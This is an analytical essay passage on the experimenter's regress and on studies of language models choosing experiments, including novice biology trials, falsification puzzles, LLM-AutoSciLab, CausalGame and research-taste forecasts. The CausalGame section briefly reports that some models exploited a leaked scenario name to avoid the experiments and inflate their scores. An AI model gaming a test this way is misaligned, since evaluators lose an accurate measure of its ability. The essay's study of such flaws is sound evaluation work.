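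Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied that physicists can get out of the circle by *calibration*, testing an instrument on a signal they already understand. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* summarizes his view that calibration supports a result independently of how anyone interprets it. Weber's critics put pulses of known energy into their cylinders and confirmed that their detectors registered them. Weber objected that real waves might have a different form, which his unusual method of analysis would pick up better. The critics then tried his method on their data and still found nothing. They also caught him in plain mistakes, such as reporting simultaneous signals in his detector and another laboratory's when he had mixed up the time zones and the recordings were more than four hours apart.

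In *Changing Order*, Collins (1985) answers that calibration need not have settled the matter, because one can always dispute whether an artificial electrical pulse resembles a gravitational wave. He thinks Weber could have defended his position for longer by rejecting the pulses as a test.

A calculation helps show which parts of this answer are right. Suppose a physicist initially gives Weber's claim a 50% chance of being true, and suppose a working detector would certainly confirm the claim if it were true. The table gives her probability for the claim after other laboratories find nothing.

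| What she believes about the other detectors | One finds nothing | Four find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 50% chance of working | 33% | 6% |
| Calibration has raised that to 90% | 9% | 0.01% |
| The same, but with a 5% chance that real waves are unlike the test pulses | 13% | 5% |

Collins's doubt, in the bottom row, applies to all the detectors at once, so building more of them can't remove it, and the probability never falls much below 5%. But the doubt doesn't bring the probability back to 50% either. To keep the question open, Weber would have needed a good reason to think the pulses were probably misleading. Physicists can look for such reasons by trying other kinds of pulse.

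Later writers mostly side with Franklin. Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, point out that the argument repeats an ancient one for scepticism. They suggest answering it as the "mitigated" sceptics did, by accepting well-supported beliefs without demanding certainty. Zuppone (2018), in *The Experimenters' Regress*, argues that scientists have scientific grounds for settling these disputes, and reinterprets Collins's cases to support this.

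The sapphire study also counts against the strong form of the regress. Collins explains there that a false low reading is easier to get than a false high one, because energy can leak out in many ways but little could keep a crystal vibrating by accident. This is a reason to trust a high reading even without knowing the crystal's true Q. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, finds a similar tension throughout Collins's major work between treating tacit knowledge as real and treating scientific findings as constructed by scientists.

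Part of the argument holds up and matters to anyone planning experiments. When new apparatus finds nothing, the experimenter can conclude little without an independent reason to think the apparatus works, and any such reason can be disputed. But the claim that only social agreement can end the dispute does not hold up, because anyone can see that two recordings made four hours apart are not simultaneous, whatever they believe about gravitational waves.

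### Tinkering

In the late 1970s, the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina observed scientists working on plant proteins at a research centre in Berkeley, California. She described them as tinkerers who used whatever equipment and materials were to hand and cared more about whether something worked than whether it was true. A few years later, the philosopher Ian Hacking wrote that most experiments don't work most of the time.

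The inventors of the TEA laser worked like this too. They tried rows of fins in place of pins and got poor results. They guessed that the electric field was too even and added wires to disturb it. The laser improved, though not for the reason they expected, and this accidental improvement led to a better design.

These trials make it harder to say how much a researcher saves by having better ideas. If a fraction *a* of her trials serves to make equipment work, and better hypotheses let her run only one *k*th as many of the others, the share of trials left is

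*a* + (1 − *a*)/*k*.

| Share of trials spent making equipment work | Trials left if she halves the rest | Trials left if she cuts the rest to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 28% |
| 40% | 70% | 46% |
| 80% | 90% | 82% |

Nobody seems to have measured *a* directly, but we can guess at it from the biology meetings that Fugelsang and colleagues analysed. The scientists first blamed the method for 47% of the results they reported. They were a little too quick to do so, and correcting for that gives about 36%. The true share of trials could be higher, since scientists probably don't present every failed run at a meeting, or lower in a field with settled methods. If *a* were 40%, a researcher who never wasted a test on a wrong hypothesis would still have to run two fifths of the original trials.

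A researcher can reduce that remainder by other means. Checkhov used craft, and Ellen's supervisor used controls that showed whether a run had worked. A researcher can also choose a question she can answer with equipment she already trusts.

### Novices with a language model

If much laboratory skill is tacit, written advice should give beginners only limited help, even when it answers their questions. Language models, programs such as ChatGPT that generate text, make it possible to test this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time. The participants worked alone on a series of biology procedures for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They were given goals but no instructions.

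Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of procedures, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a benefit even if models had doubled the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the steps before stopping.

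Models helped novices more with computer-based problems, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). The two studies used different tasks and participants, so the contrast only suggests that it is harder to help people do the work than answer questions about it.

Lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain the whole result. Hong and colleagues expected keeping cells alive to be hard, because people traditionally learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like from a mentor. Yet 55% of participants with only the internet succeeded, as did 69% of those with models, who succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and a video can show some of what Collins calls ostensive knowledge. Participants struggled more with a task that depended on choosing the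 right materials, where the models often gave them wrong answers. Those answers were failures of explicit knowledge, and newer models may well make fewer of them. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and participants had four hours of training in how to use them.

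## How language models perform when they choose the tests

The novices in that trial did the laboratory work, and the language models only gave advice. Other researchers have let models choose the tests in simulations that return results immediately. Many of these models came out in 2024 or 2025 and have newer successors, so current models may score higher.

### Wason's puzzle with new rules

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the 2-4-6 puzzle for eight models from 2024 and 2025. A model might start with 97, 67 and 37. The hidden rule could be that all three numbers are prime, that all are positive, that they never increase, or that at least one is prime. The model states its best guess, tests three numbers of its own, and learns whether they fit the rule. It runs 45 tests this way, but unlike Wason's students, it never learns whether a guess is right. The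 models chose their tests without help from added software.

Success over 80 games ranged from 6% for the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. GPT-4o, from 2024, named the right rule in nine games, each time before its first test. Its 45 tests per game never led it to the right rule, yet it would rank as the most efficient model by tests per solved game, with an average of zero.

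Jhaveri and colleagues measured confirmation bias by dividing the number of negative tests of the model's latest guess by the number of positive ones. With ordinary instructions, the ratio ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. In Wason's study, students whose first announcement was right averaged 1.79, and those whose first announcement was wrong averaged 0.24. The comparison is rough because Wason's students all had the same rule to find and could learn that an announcement was wrong.

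Models that ran a larger share of negative tests generally solved more games. But negative testing can't fully explain this, because three models did better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, even though they ran a smaller share of negative tests.

| Model (2025) | Success, answering directly | Success, reasoning first | Ratio, answering directly | Ratio, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
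| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

### When a positive test is the right one

Klayman and Ha pointed out that a positive test is the better choice when a guess is too broad. For example, if a model guesses "all positive" and the true rule is "all prime", only a positive test, such as 9, 8, 6, can expose the mistake.

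Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that their rules are generally broad. Most are, but three of the 16 rules in the test set are narrow. One requires all the numbers to be prime, another requires them to be cubes, and the third requires them to end in 1. Their ratio therefore counts some sensible tests as bias.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) deals with the objection much better. It uses categories instead of numbers, partly because models have probably read about the original puzzle. A model might see the names of a bat, a bird and a tarsier when the hidden rule is "animal". It will probably begin with a narrower guess, such as "vertebrate". A test can show that this guess is too narrow only if it includes animals that aren't vertebrates, such as three insects. The model has 20 turns for tests and guesses, and it learns whether each guess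 is right.

Twelve models from 2025 and early 2026 each played 100 games, choosing their tests without added software. GPT-5.2-Chat, from December 2025, won 75% of its games, and GPT-5-Nano, from August 2025, won 12%. Bertolazzi and colleagues measured bias as the share of a model's tests that were positive, meaning that the model expected them to fit its hypothesis. That share was 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and between 66% and 82% for the models that answered without reasoning first. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the share of positive tests and success was −0.78. According to their statistical model, a typical language model would win about 71% of games if a quarter of its tests were positive and 24% if three quarters were.

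A separate language model checked how each hypothesis related to the hidden rule. For almost every model tested, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the test turns. Models that ran more positive tests refuted far fewer of their own wrong hypotheses (a correlation of −0.94), so positive testing was a poor strategy in this game.

Positive testing was a poor strategy because of how Bertolazzi and colleagues designed the game. A model that always tested cases outside its hypothesis would do well in this game, but badly in one where first guesses were usually too broad. The results are good evidence that some models rely on positive tests where these don't work, but weaker evidence that the winning models could tell which kind of test they needed.

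Refuting a hypothesis helps only if the model can think of a better one. GPT-OSS-20B, from August 2025, ran a smaller share of positive tests than GPT-5.2-Chat and refuted its own hypotheses more often, but won fewer games. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter or number of vowels. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test people on these games or try to change the models' behaviour.

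### Instructions and training

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two methods that had worked with people. In one, they told the model to pick a feature of the example and test its opposite. In the other, they asked it to find two rules, as in the DAX-MED version of the puzzle. The table gives average success across the models, counting the Qwen3 models in both rows.

| | Ordinary instructions | Think in opposites | Find two rules |
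|---|---|---|---|
| Six models that reasoned first | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models that answered directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The rise from 42% to 56% reported in the paper's summary matches only the models that reasoned first. Finding two rules helped people greatly but made the other models worse on average. Perhaps these models gained little from a second rule because they had no chance to work out what it implied.

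Training could replace the instruction to think in opposites. Jhaveri and colleagues used tests that Qwen3-32B had chosen under that instruction to train the smaller Qwen3-8B to choose similar ones under ordinary instructions. Qwen3-8B's success rate almost tripled.

Some of the benefit carried over to a causal problem that psychologists first designed for children. The model has to discover which of four or eight objects turn on a machine, and whether the machine needs one or all of them. Models trained on the number puzzle did better than untrained ones, though not as well as untrained models that received the opposites instruction directly. That instruction raised Qwen3-32B's success from 57% to 86% when the model reasoned first. No humans played this version.

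Training on the number puzzle also helped Qwen3-8B correct its own mistakes in competition mathematics. With up to five more attempts at each problem it got wrong, it solved 60% of one problem set, compared with 33% before training. Qwen3-32B did not improve significantly. A model that learns to look for counterexamples in one task can evidently do so in another, at least if it is small and makes many mistakes.

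### Finding where rival laws disagree

Tests in these puzzles cost nothing, but *LLM-AutoSciLab* is a system for finding scientific laws with a limited number of experiments. As Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, describe it, the system combines language models with ordinary software and works in a loop:

1. A small language model proposes many possible laws. A larger one picks a favourite, some alternatives, and a range of conditions worth testing.
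2. Software works out what each law predicts under those conditions and chooses the experiment where the predictions differ most.
3. A simulated laboratory returns the result. Other software adjusts the constants in each law to fit all the results so far, and checks whether the best law stays the same when it refits random samples of the data.
4. The system records what it has learned and starts again. Once one law looks stable, it chooses experiments that will pin down the details of that law.

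Suppose the system has two candidate laws for how the speed of a reaction depends on the concentration *C* of an ingredient. Under the first, the speed is *C*/(1 + *C*), which levels off as *C* increases. Under the second, the speed is half the square root of *C*, which keeps rising.

| Concentration | First law predicts | Second law predicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
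| 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 2.50 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 5.00 | 4.01 |

An experiment at a concentration of 1 could not distinguish the two laws, however precisely the laboratory measured the speed. At 100, a speed near 1 would rule out the second law, and a speed near 5 would rule out the first. A speed of 3 would count against both, and the language models would have to propose another law.

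Kabra and colleagues tried the system on altered laws of physics, the speeds of enzyme reactions, and networks of genes that switch each other on and off. The larger language model was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024. The table shows the share of problems in which each method recovered the exact form of the law or network.

| Method | Physics | Enzymes | Gene networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 6% | 0% | 0% |
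| GPT-4o-mini with code | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Best method without a language model | 25% | 32% | 7% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 68% | 35% | 31% |

The language model almost always failed on its own, so the full system's success is weak evidence of GPT-4o-mini's skill at choosing experiments. The software also needed the model's ideas. The best competing method on enzymes was *Bayesian experimental design*, which calculates which experiments would be informative but considers only a fixed set of possible laws. It found seven of the nine easy laws, while LLM-AutoSciLab found five. LLM-AutoSciLab did better overall because it found 43% of the hard laws, while Bayesian experimental design found none.

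Even that comparison is shaky, because the published percentages are consistent with LLM-AutoSciLab being scored on 57 enzyme problems and its rival on 38, only three of them hard. The leads in physics and gene networks are much larger and therefore more convincing.

Kabra and colleagues say their system, LLM-AutoSciLab, needs two to five times fewer experiments than the strongest competing methods. On the enzyme problems, they report that it needed 20 experiments and Bayesian experimental design needed 60, a ratio of 3, but a separate calculation gives a ratio of 2.3 to 2.5. The saving looks real, although its size is uncertain. When they removed the step that looks for disagreement between laws, performance fell substantially on all three kinds of problem, which is good evidence that the choice of experiment mattered. The simulated laboratories made no measurement errors, and the comparisons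 did not include human scientists.

### Asking for new ideas when the old ones fail

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) divides the work more sharply between the language model and other software. The language model, GPT-5.6 Luna from 2026, only proposes laws. The software calculates each law's probability and chooses the experiment for which the probable laws' predictions differ most, which approximately maximizes expected information gain. If even the best law predicts badly, the software prompts the language model for more laws.

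Requesting new laws when the current ones fit poorly is a practical answer to the objection that calculating information gain doesn't help if the true explanation is missing from the list. In one enzyme problem, the software detected an inadequate fit after 15 experiments and requested new laws, one of which sharply cut the prediction error.

Murphy allowed the system 25 experiments on each enzyme problem, six on each simulated diabetic patient and ten on each simulated nerve cell. He scored it on how well it predicted the results of new experiments, which is easier than finding the exact law. For the same number of experiments, it predicted better than its rivals on all three kinds of problem. On enzymes, the rivals included LLM-AutoSciLab, which ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. That comparison leaves out 56 of the 171 attempted runs because the version of LLM-AutoSciLab he used could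 not be scored at every stage of those runs.

Murphy also tested GPT-5.6 Luna without the software. In one version it chose its own experiments, and in another it received the results of the experiments that the full system had chosen. In both versions it had to predict new results directly, without fitting equations, and it did worse than the full system. Because it did worse even with the same data, at least part of the full system's advantage came from analysing results and not from choosing experiments. Murphy compared the system only with other software and models, not with people.

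### Results that mislead

A careful reader could take the results of those simulations at face value, but *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game where the obvious reading is often wrong. A model designs drones by deciding how strongly to protect seven parts. It can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches, but sees the damage only on those that return. It then submits a final design, which the game tests on 1,000 drones.

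In one group of scenarios, a working antenna reveals a drone's position to the enemy, so drones with broken antennas are more likely to return. If many returning drones have damaged antennas, a model may choose to protect antennas better, which gets more drones shot down.

| Method | Drones that survive |
|---|---|
| Keep the starting design | 49% |
| Pick a design at random | 52% |
| Send random batches, then have a language model analyse them | 57.5% on average |
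| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), choosing its own batches | 68% |
| Best possible design | 78–85%, depending on the scenario |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result of 30 models, including some from 2026 such as GPT-5.5. All 30 used a basic program that let them send out drones and run their own analyses. In a separate test of five models, a more capable program for coding agents raised survival by an average of 6.9 percentage points. More time to reason did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its ordinary reasoning setting, 67.8% at a higher one and 65.4% at the highest.

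The best possible design is too strict a standard for judging how well a model experiments, because finding it for certain could take more than 200 drones. If a model sends out ten batches of 20, a design with a true survival rate of 70% can show anywhere from about 50% to 90% survival in a single batch. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 found a good antenna setting, with which 70% of the drones survived, but then submitted a worse one, an easy mistake to make with so little data. A fairer standard would be the score of skilled people, or of an ideal statistical method, with the same 200 drones, but Chen and colleagues give neither.

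The models' explanations are stronger evidence of a weakness. Chen and colleagues used other language models to mark the final reports, and only 5–7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning. Even many of the successful designs seem to have come from trial and error. In 74% of the antenna sessions they examined, the model tried no more than two settings for at least one part. That isn't always bad practice, since an experimenter with seven parts and ten batches has to leave some parts unchanged.

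The game's software accidentally revealed the name of the hidden scenario, which gave some models a way to avoid the experiments. Models that repeated the name in their reports kept an average of 18.5 percentage points more drones alive than they did after Chen and colleagues fixed the leak. The main results come from the corrected version. This kind of leak is a serious problem for any test of efficiency because a model that finds the answer in the software will seem to need very few experiments.

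### Planning a study from the beginning

The designers of all these tasks had already decided what the model could vary and measure. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues left more of the planning to seven models, mostly from 2025. Each model read about a new machine-learning method and wrote a plan for testing it. GPT-5.2 compared each plan with the one in the published paper and scored it out of 30. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 18.6, and the average was 14.8.

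The models were better at deciding which kinds of experiment to run than at choosing suitable data, measures and methods for comparison, though a model could lose marks for a good choice that differed from the authors'. The task experts in the cola study had a similar weakness, since their designs were logical but often impractical. Nobody ran the models' planned experiments, so the scores don't measure how many experiments a model would need to reach an answer.

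### Learning an unknown game by acting

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of machine reasoning, built *ARC-AGI-3* to compare how efficiently people and AI systems explore. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to find out by playing what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) scores a system by how many actions it takes to finish a level, compared with people playing it for the first time. The score is the human number divided by the system's number, squared. If the human number is 20, a system that takes 25 actions scores 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves does not lower the score, however long it takes.

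People can solve all the games in the test, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% when it came out in March 2026. Newer models have since replaced those systems, so those early scores are a poor guide to how well current models explore.

The people in this comparison were ordinary players, not scientists, and they played games that people can learn without training. If a system matched them, that would be strong evidence that it explores efficiently in a small world with clear feedback, but much weaker evidence of how well it would explore in a laboratory, where an experiment can fail for reasons nobody has thought of.

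## Whether more capable AI researchers would need fewer experiments

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research itself. How much faster the research would then go depends partly on how many experiments the systems would need, because an experiment in this field usually means training or running a model on expensive chips. The argument that better researchers could get round a shortage of chips has three premises:

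1. Computing power for experiments limits how fast AI research can go.
2. A more skilled researcher needs fewer experiments for each finding.
3. AI systems will become more skilled than the best human researchers.

If all three are true, AI systems will get more findings from the same chips, and the shortage will slow progress less. The argument doesn't establish how much less, since it would hold even if a system saved only one experiment in 20, which would change very little. A company would also probably use the saved computing power to run other experiments, so the total number might not fall.

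Forecasters call much of this skill *research taste*, the ability to pick research questions and experiments that turn out to be worth running.

### Is computing power the limit?

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee. The copies had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, so the company had 900 times as much mental labour, while its computing power grew only at the usual rate. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that most of the five said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments. They guessed that AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were.

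Five people are a small sample, and the interviewers found them through their own professional networks. But forecasters in a separate study were also cautious. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports forecasts by experts and by superforecasters, people with very good forecasting records. The median expert gave a threefold acceleration in AI progress only a 20.5% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 18%, even assuming that AI systems beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month.

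The best objection is that some AI research needs little computing power, such as improving prompts, improving the software around a model, and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, often on a small set of examples). A company with almost unlimited labour could shift its effort to this kind of research. It could also use chips for research that would otherwise serve customers, or have its AI workers earn money to buy more chips, as one interviewee expected. Computing power therefore probably limits some kinds of AI research severely and others hardly at all.

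### What fewer experiments would save

Suppose experiments take up a share *s* of a project's time. Greater skill divides the number of experiments by *k*, but makes each one *m* times as long. The project then takes this fraction of its original time:

(1 − *s*) + *sm*/*k*

The table gives the result when experiments take up 80% of the time.

| Number of experiments | Each as long as before | Each twice as long |
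|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 60% | 100% |
| A quarter as many | 40% | 60% |
| A tenth as many | 28% | 36% |

Halving the number of experiments saves no time if each one takes twice as long. Because of the other work, the project still takes at least 20% of its original time, however few experiments the researcher needs.

AI systems could speed up that other work too. If they did it ten times as fast but needed as many experiments, the project would take 82% of its original time. If they also halved the number of experiments, it would take 42%. Choosing experiments well therefore saves a larger share of the project's time once coding is fast.

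The interviewees' guesses imply very different amounts of this skill. Suppose that experiments take 80% of the time, that the copies do everything else 30 times as fast, and that progress speeds up as much as projects do. The company would then have to cut its total experiment time by a factor of about 1.6 to double the pace, and by a factor of about 18 to reach 20 times the pace.

Schunn and Anderson's study provides one real value for *k*. The memory researchers ran an average of 2.8 experiments and the other professors 4.8, so *k* is about 1.7. If all the experiments took equally long, the project would take 67% of its original time. But if the memory researchers' larger experiments took twice as long, it would take 113%.

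Forecasters can't directly apply this uncertain ratio to AI research, where a larger experiment uses more chips. More importantly, the ratio compares specialists with people from a neighbouring field. AI companies already employ specialists, so forecasters need a ratio that compares specialists with more capable researchers, which no study of professors can provide.

### Where the savings might come from

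The five interviewees disagreed about how much better experiments could get. One thought that many people already choose experiments very well, and that random variation in the results limits how well anyone can choose them.

Suppose a new training method raises a score by one standard deviation, measured across repeat runs. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a conventional statistical test needs about 17 runs each of the old and new methods, however skilled she is. Skill can still help her choose a score that varies less between runs, or see that the comparison isn't worth making.

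Another interviewee suggested that the value of experiments follows a power law, meaning that a few are worth far more than the rest. Suppose a team could run 100 equally expensive experiments, and ten of them would provide 80% of the useful results. A researcher who can't tell which ten they are would have to run 80 experiments to expect that much, while a researcher who can tell would need to run only those ten, so *k* is 8. This saving depends on whether anyone can recognise the best experiments before running them.

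Researchers also waste experiments on subtle mistakes. One interviewee described misunderstanding a question, running an experiment on it, and realising from the results that the question was misguided. AI systems might avoid some of these mistakes, and they could also watch every run and stop the hopeless ones early.

Researchers can also save computing power by testing ideas on smaller models, which makes *m* less than 1. They already do this, and faster coding would let them do more of it. But some methods work only at a large scale. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A team that tested this method only on small models could wrongly reject it.

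### How forecasts represent research taste

AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, includes supporting forecasts. One of these, the *Takeoff Forecast*, treats coding and research taste as separate skills. It defines a superhuman coder as a system that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as an AI company's best coder. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system per human researcher on 5% of its computing power. The coding tasks include setting up experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

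The same group's later *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives taste a central role:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and computing power, and neither can fully replace the other, so a company that already has plenty of coders gains little from more of them. But if its research taste doubles, its research effort doubles without more chips. The group's earlier model counted only labour, and adding computing power for experiments moved the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder about a year later.

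The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Taste grows by a constant factor of about 1.5 with each standard deviation.

| Standard deviations above the median researcher | Value per experiment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times the median |
| 2 | 2.3 times |
| 3.1 (99.9th percentile) | 3.7 times |
| 6.2 | 14 times |
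| 9 | 45 times |

No researcher who has ever lived fits the last two rows. One reader, who had discussed the model with its makers, asked whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would really have ideas that much better. A member of the team replied that the full model includes limits that slow the growth of taste, and that steady proportional growth is a good approximation near the human range.

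His evidence was a survey of 12 people. If taste grows steadily, the gain per standard deviation should be the same between the 90th percentile and the top researcher as between the median and the top. The median ratio of these gains in the answers was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if she is the best of 100. Both ratios fit the assumption well, but they are based on people's beliefs, and he advised treating them with great caution. Because the survey was about human researchers, it can't support the rows beyond the human range.

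The same reader also questioned averaging the taste of everyone at the company, as the model does, because the best researchers often set the direction for the rest. If they already choose most of the important experiments, giving everyone else their taste would give the company much less than a 3.7-fold gain.

The model's makers also ask whether better taste alone could keep accelerating research, without more chips or further gains in coding. Better taste leads to better AI systems, which have better taste, but new ideas become harder to find. In the median result with the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the makers, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research takes 20% longer than the one before. If the first took a year, five doublings would take 7.4 years. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. In 17%, each takes at least about 30% less time,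 and five doublings would take 2.8 years or less if the first again took a year.

These percentages mostly reflect uncertainty about the model's settings among its makers. They based their estimate of how quickly taste improves on how fast AI systems had passed through the range of human performance on various measures, and they say many of the model's other numbers are intuitive guesses.

### Does taste wear out?

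Oliver Sourbut, who has written about exploration in AI, objects that such models treat taste as a general ability. In a comment on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he describes taste as a learned sense of which experiments will be informative. He says researchers gain it by running experiments or learning about other people's, and that it loses value as research advances because intuitions from small models may fail on larger ones. An AI system could read every textbook and interview every expert, but he argues that this would give it a single boost, which would then fade.

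This objection could be a strong one. Suppose a team's taste doubles, so it makes findings twice as fast from the same number of experiments. If the fraction of its taste that fades each month is proportional to the pace of findings, that fraction doubles too. Because the team also has twice as much taste, it loses four times as much each month, and it must learn four times as much from each experiment as before to stay at its new level.

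Sourbut also suspects that thinking longer about experiments has sharply diminishing returns. If the quality of proposals follows a bell curve and a system always recognises its best one, the best of ten proposals is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above.

But this result depends on the value of experiments following a bell curve. If it follows a power law instead, the best of a large batch can be far better than the best of a small one. Under one such law, 100 times as many proposals would make the best one about ten times as valuable. A system could also improve its earlier proposals instead of starting over. Either way, it would need to be able to tell which proposals are good.

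AI systems might also build up taste much faster than people. A scientist learns from the experiments she runs, reads about or hears about, while copies of one AI system could learn from every experiment a company runs. Developers could also train a system to predict the results of tens of thousands of past experiments, far more than any person could study. If it could then reliably predict the results of some new experiments, the company could skip them.

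These replies make it plausible that AI systems will learn more from each experiment, but not that they will learn enough to make up for the loss. Whether they will depends on how well taste carries over to new methods and larger models, which Sourbut leaves open. The psychological studies partly support each side. Subject knowledge helped the memory researchers, but Harrison and Schunn's graduate students did about as well outside their own field as in it.

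### Measuring taste in AI systems

One way to measure taste is to test how well someone predicts which research will be influential. TastyBench, a small test from 2025, asked models to rank 38 papers on training language models by how quickly other papers would cite them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly when they saw only each paper's core idea. No people took the test, so it can't show whether the models were worse than researchers. Citations also depend on how well known the researchers are and how fashionable the topic is, and a paper can attract many without reducing the number of experiments anyone needs to run.

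*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experts' judgments instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first the researchers agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. After discussion, judgments that a researcher was strongly confident in matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that experts agree on these pairs 77% of the time. Anthropic adds that a more common measure gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

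| Judge | Agreement with the chosen answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Fable 5, low reasoning effort | 48% |
| Fable 5, maximum reasoning effort | 60% |
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% |

Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, had the best result of the 19 models, at 60%, and the others did no better than chance. Its score is weak evidence of taste, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one scored that well. When Fable 5 scored proposals one at a time, it improved from 46% to 58% with more reasoning, which makes luck less likely, although both results come from the same pairs.

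The models made some avoidable mistakes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Better instructions or training might therefore improve the scores considerably.

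Other researchers have tested whether language models can predict the results of experiments, which is closer to the skill that would save computing power. One commenter on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) and two studies of AI-generated research ideas. The commenter concludes that models from about a year earlier, with suitable software or fine-tuning, had roughly the research taste of a PhD student at a top institution.

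That is much more favourable than the TASTE result, but the tasks differ. A model may be able to predict which of two methods will score higher without knowing which question is worth asking. The models in TASTE also had no special training for the task, so training might raise their scores.

### Would agreeing with experts save experiments?

A system that agreed perfectly with experienced researchers could save them time by sorting proposals, but it might not reduce the number of experiments they need, because it would repeat their mistakes. Nobody ran the proposals in TASTE as part of the test, so its answers show which ones researchers preferred, not which would have produced more knowledge for the same computing power.

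The test also can't identify a judge who is much better than the experts. Suppose each pair has one truly better proposal, and researchers are equally good at picking it and make their mistakes independently. If any two of them agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time. A judge who was always right would then score only about 87%, while one who matched the experts' every choice, mistakes included, would score 100%.

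Agreement among researchers is poor evidence that they are right if they share a mistaken belief. About 23% of the disagreements in TASTE came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. Experiments could settle many of these disagreements. Another 21% came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, so a single score can hide a disagreement about what the research is for.

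Researchers could test the claim more directly by giving human teams and AI systems the same open question and the same limit on computation, then comparing how much computation each uses to reach a correct answer. The totals would need to include failed runs, repeats and the computation the AI systems use for reasoning. The tests of LLM-AutoSciLab and similar systems limited the number of experiments but included no human teams.
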